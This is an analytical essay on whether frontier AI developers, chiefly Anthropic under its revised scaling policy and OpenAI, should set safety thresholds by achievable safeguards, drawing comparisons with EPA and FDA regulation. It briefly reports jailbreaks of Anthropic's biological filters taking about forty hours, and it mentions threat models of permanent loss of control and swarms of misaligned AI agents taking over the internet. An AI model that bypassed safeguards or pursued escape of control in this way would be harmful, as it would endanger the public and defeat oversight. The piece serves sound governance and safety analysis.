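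The published tiers describe capabilities instead. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as its Critical threshold. OpenAI may release a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". If it isn't, OpenAI must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it already used in 2025.

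The framework also refers to safety margins. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This precaution allows for uncertainty about what a model can do, but not about the number of attackers or the strength of the safeguards. In the invented calculation, changing those two inputs moved the limit from 1.3 to 34.

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the new framework covers it because the European Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not published any tiers for this risk. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

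OpenAI must also record significant changes to the framework, with its reasons, and publish them within 30 days. It may need to change the framework soon, because Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, fits the description of Tier 3, the highest tier for cyberattacks. The May framework has no higher tier for a more dangerous successor.

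## Is it reasonable to set AI thresholds by what is achievable?

No law sets a tolerable chance of catastrophe for AI developers, so for now each company chooses what to base its thresholds on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, later led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The rewrite deliberately moved from basing requirements on tolerable harm to basing them on achievable safeguards. Karnofsky (2026) gives his personal reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the old safeguard requirements came from "abstract views of what risk mitigations would make risk low". He now thinks a company should set itself targets that are ambitious but achievable, and that it can't do this while also working backwards from a low level of risk.

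### If one careful developer stops

Anthropic mainly argues that no single company controls the total risk from AI. It says that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that in June the company wanted developers to create a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The company also warned that one developer slowing down alone could make the world less safe.

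A simple model shows when this is true. Let a be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the careful company's models, and b the chance from its rivals' models. While both are small, the total is about a + b. If the careful company stops, a falls to zero and b changes to b′, so stopping raises the total only if b′ − b is greater than a.

Suppose the careful company's models carry a risk (a) of 1 in 1,000 and its rivals' models a risk (b) of 5 in 1,000. Stopping increases total risk only if it raises the rivals' risk by more than a fifth, to above 6 in 1,000. If the company's own risk also grew to 5 in 1,000, the rivals' risk would have to more than double. So the argument for continuing gets weaker as the company's models get more dangerous, which is when a threshold is supposed to matter. The argument is also about total harm, not about which safeguards are achievable. To use it, a company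 has to estimate the rivals' risk if it stops (b′), which is even harder than estimating the risk from its own models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the company has a large influence on its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If this acceleration outweighs Anthropic's influence on its rivals' practices, b would fall when Anthropic stopped.

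Karnofsky believes that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather slow down together and races only because it fears the others will. One commenter on his post compared the old promise to pause to nuclear deterrence, which works only if the enemy expects you to retaliate even when retaliating no longer helps you. A believable promise to pause might similarly have restrained the race, but only among companies that wanted a slower one. Another commenter objected to treating caution as a fixed trait, since a developer that moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless rival is no longer cautious.

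In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own. He expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its competitors raise money. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though its policy did not clearly require it to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace its development.

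This is weak evidence against Karnofsky, because share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic held back releases rather than halting all development. But it shows that companies have options between stopping and racing. An argument against one company stopping alone doesn't rule out holding back a release or restricting who can use a dangerous ability.

### Targets that a company can reach

Karnofsky's other main argument is about how requirements affect the people who have to meet them. He gives Anthropic's ASL-3 protection against jailbreaks as a partial success. Many departments had to cooperate to build classifiers, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners that host the models to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very much like its policy, although he is unsure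 whether it was worth the effort.

Preparing for ASL-4 was different because the goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he thinks a runner will finish faster by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record.

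Anthropic employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic could probably have met that weaker requirement without some of its most prominent new controls. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from routine security.

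Critics questioned even the success against jailbreaks. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum hosting the discussion, replied that people could jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours, a minor inconvenience for someone building a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that his public example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections weren't meant to cover. One of the people behind that example then wrote that getting past the biological filters had taken more like 40 hours, and that the flaw no longer existed after they reported it. Forty hours is a real improvement on ten, but a determined group could easily spare that much time. Achievable targets do seem to lead to real work on safeguards, but the safeguards may still fall far short of what the danger requires.

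### Was the promise to pause ever unconditional?

Karnofsky also argues that companies mislead people when they make promises they won't keep. This led to a dispute about what Anthropic had promised. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

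Hubinger now says he was describing what the text required, not predicting that it would stay the same. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and every version had an exception for dangerous rivals. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved to be. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He is less sure how many people made important decisions because of it, since he has seen few specific examples.

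The promise had a narrow exception, which applied only when a less careful rival had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. A company well ahead of the field could not have used it. As GovAI explains, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if competitors did less. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the default then applies, and it has gone from strict to lenient.

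Habryka gives an example of how an unrealistic promise can do harm. People told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, and he replied that China would steal the weights. They answered that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. If he remembers these conversations correctly, the promise made racing look safer than it was. This supports Karnofsky's point about honesty, but not necessarily his new approach. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he also thinks the company should stop scaling and campaign for a pause.

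### Can an achievable limit ever say stop?

If a company sets its safety thresholds only by what is achievable, it can always meet them and continue, however dangerous its model is, because it can always achieve at least the safeguards it already has.

Anthropic's policy is a partial exception. The company promises to delay if it has a clear lead, and it clarified in April 2026 that it may pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic has no duty to use its freedom to stop, and outsiders cannot check a threshold that depends on what its chief executive believes. One commenter noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports must weigh the benefits against the risks, but nothing in the policy obliges the executives to follow the result.

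Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' worse behaviour as a "basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. He takes little comfort in comparisons with competitors, because a company can be more careful than all of them and still cause a catastrophe. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic makes a long, expensive pause. The November pause could become a test of his prediction, but it was only days old in early December.

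Karnofsky, making Anthropic's case, describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a pause in that zone would look like raising a false alarm. A commenter called aysja replied that if nobody can measure the risk, companies can't know whether their own models are safe, which is a reason for more caution. Anthropic had instead removed its red lines. Karnofsky answered that a flexible policy is not necessarily more reckless, because it may put the company in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

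Aysja has the stronger argument about Anthropic's own risk. Ambiguous evidence makes it harder to persuade other people to act, but it doesn't make a model safer. Karnofsky's answer works only if Anthropic reduces the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds, and the same ambiguity makes that hard to establish. Removing fixed limits also has a practical drawback. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from press coverage, worried that danger could now increase slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

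The last objection is about who decides what is achievable. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause. The new policy relieves that pressure, but the company still has a financial interest in deciding that an expensive safeguard is impractical. Another commenter was astonished that people could discuss the change at length without mentioning how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its share offering. A financial interest doesn't prove that a judgement is wrong, but it gives outsiders good reason to want someone else to make the judgement.

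### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about the rewrite but grew more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: pausing alone, keeping the promise but using the exception for rivals, or openly dropping the promise and adding other measures. They preferred the last, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They welcomed the Risk Reports, in which the company explains why it goes ahead and also covers models it uses only internally. But they thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admitted an unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release, it would attract less attention than if it broke a promise to pause.

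Williams and Freund's three options omit a fourth, which is to keep a fixed limit but choose one the company would really obey. Anthropic, for instance, could have kept its promise to pause for the few dangers it considered worst and dropped it for the rest. Williams and Freund do suggest other firm commitments that would burden a company little, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

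Karnofsky hopes other companies will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's actual reports, but Williams and Freund worried that those companies would copy only the weaker commitments. Later revisions have not clearly confirmed either prediction.

Their most useful criticism follows from Anthropic's own reasoning. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone, and in March 2026 they thought it was doing less than this reasoning required. Amodei has since done more. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for democratic governments to help companies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. In November he outlined a law with audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still describes pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible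 and undesirable".

### What the emissions record supports

Karnofsky says governments find it much easier to require practices that companies already follow. The history of toxic air pollutants supports this part of his case, since EPA issued standards much faster once it could take a technology-based approach, starting from what the cleanest plants already achieved.

But the harm-based program stalled largely because nobody had settled how much risk was acceptable, and AI developers haven't settled that either. The technology-based rules also held every large plant of the same type to the same minimum standard, so a plant that cleaned up did not lose business to dirtier rivals. Anthropic's policy cannot solve this collective action problem, because when one AI company adopts an achievable standard, its competitors remain free to do less.

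The car limits of 1970 are harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's view on ambitious targets. By his reasoning, a target so far out of reach should have led to gambles and evasion, yet the industry met it, years late. However, carmakers had a precise target, a simple test of progress and the same limit as their competitors. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, had no simple way to measure progress towards it, and would have had to meet it alone. ASL-4 may therefore have been a problem more because it was vague and applied to only one company than because it was too ambitious.

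Before 1970, limits on car emissions were weaker and required only what existing technology could achieve, so the industry had little reason to improve that technology. A few leading AI developers could likewise keep the achievable standard low, even without any agreement between them, by not investing in safeguards that regulators might later require.

### What drug regulation adds

Karnofsky writes that his industry-wide recommendations resemble "an FDA-inspired regime", because developers would have to make a case that their risks are low and could choose how to make it. The two are similar in that respect, but the FDA can reject the case. When it asked companies to withdraw ranitidine but let contaminated tuberculosis drugs stay on sale, the FDA, rather than the manufacturers, weighed the benefits against the risks.

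The FDA's generous temporary limits for some antidepressants suggest that an independent regulator can still take feasibility into account. But the FDA publishes the normal limit beside the temporary one, so anyone can see how much it has relaxed the limit.

Drug limits also rest on data about doses, and AI has no equivalent data. No experiment can show how many catastrophes a given model would cause, and forecasters disagree widely about related risks.

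This difference is smaller than it appears, because regulators never observe the tiny cancer risks they accept from impurities. They calculate these risks from animal data with a cautious rule. AI developers could also agree on a cautious rule, such as using the high end of expert estimates for the number of attackers. That rule would be much less reliable than one based on animal data, because even the high end could be wrong. But regulators decided how much cancer risk to accept even though they could not measure it in people.

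The table compares four conditions that made achievable limits more defensible in the older cases.

| Condition | Emissions and drinking water | Drugs | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that people can measure repeatedly | Emissions measurable at each source; cancer risk estimated | Animal studies and large trials | Tests of ability and some incidents, but no record of catastrophes |
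| An independent judge | EPA, with review by courts | FDA, which can refuse approval | Mostly the developer; the EU can fine companies but has set no tolerable probability |
| A floor that rises with the best performer | Best 12% of existing plants, with reviews at least every eight years | Solvents reduced as far as practical | "State of the art" in the EU's voluntary code; Anthropic's promise to try to match rivals |
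| A duty to publish the gap | A health goal and a legal limit for drinking water | Normal and temporary limits for some impurities | Anthropic's Risk Reports, under its own policy |

AI developers and governments could supply most of what is missing, except a record of harm, which nobody should want to gain by experience. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says they verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. That would make it harder for Anthropic to mislead people about its safeguards, but the evaluators would still not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

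### Two columns and two numbers

Anthropic's two lists of safeguards closely resemble EPA's two numbers for drinking water, the health goal and the legal limit. This format lets each organization admit that the ideal is out of reach without claiming that the achievable level is safe. That is the best argument for Anthropic's format, and it answers the complaint that a company must choose between a promise it can't keep and no standard at all.

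The comparison with water limits fails in several ways. A water supplier that exceeds the limit breaks the law, and it can't rewrite the limit. Anthropic wrote both of its lists and can revise them, and laws such as California's let a company decide what its own framework requires.

EPA must make the gap between its drinking water limits and its health goals as small as it can. Anthropic has no such duty, since it says only that it will "strive to advance" its industry recommendations. EPA's gap can also be measured, whereas the distance between ASL-3 protections and a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become more likely is a matter of opinion. The limit for vinyl chloride, for example, is 2 parts per billion above the goal, and anyone could see if EPA widened that gap.

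Anthropic must discuss the gap between the safeguards it recommends and those it has in its Risk Reports, which is more than most of its competitors promise. But it can redact the reports, and its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. In April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request such reviews, which helps a little. One commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that recommendations would persuade anybody while their author ignored them, and compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat. That criticism is too harsh if the company really can't comply alone, but it is fair for any safeguard that Anthropic could adopt alone and has chosen only to recommend.

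### When a mistake cannot be undone

For toxic air, Congress accepted a delay of up to eight years between setting a technology standard and checking the remaining risk. Suppose a plant caused one more cancer case a year than EPA would tolerate. An eight-year delay would result in about eight extra cases, which is serious, but EPA could then tighten the standard and prevent further excess cases.

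A small chance of an irreversible catastrophe is different, because a stricter standard adopted afterwards would be too late for the victims, and perhaps for everyone if the catastrophe was a permanent loss of control over AI. Pfizer could recall its contaminated tablets, but a company can't recall a model's weights once a thief has published them. The risk also accumulates. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in eight years is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%.

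People checking later would also have little evidence to use. In the other 92% of cases, eight years pass without a catastrophe and the safeguards appear to have worked. If the true risk were only 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of eight years without a catastrophe would be 99.9%. That outcome is therefore only about 1.08 times as likely under the small risk as under one a hundred times larger, so it is very weak evidence for either. Near misses and tests can provide more evidence, but someone has to decide in advance which results would be bad enough to stop.

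There may not be much time for a second stage either. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reports on its risks every three to six months, far more often than EPA reviews a standard, but even at that rate it would publish only a few reports in the period he describes.

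Anthropic could reply that if a careful company pauses alone, a reckless one may take the lead, and that may be impossible to reverse too. This is why the case for a fixed limit on harm is much stronger when the limit applies to every developer. But the reply justifies continuing only if the careful company lowers the total risk by doing so, and a company can't show that just by having used the best safeguards it had.

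For frequent, recoverable harms such as ordinary fraud or minor hacking, it is reasonable to set thresholds by what is achievable, because developers can see those harms and improve their safeguards. For irreversible catastrophes, achievable safeguards make sense as a minimum, but someone also has to check the remaining risk against a limit before the model is released or used widely inside the company. As long as developers make that check themselves and don't publish the limit, the public has to trust them to stop if the risk exceeds it.
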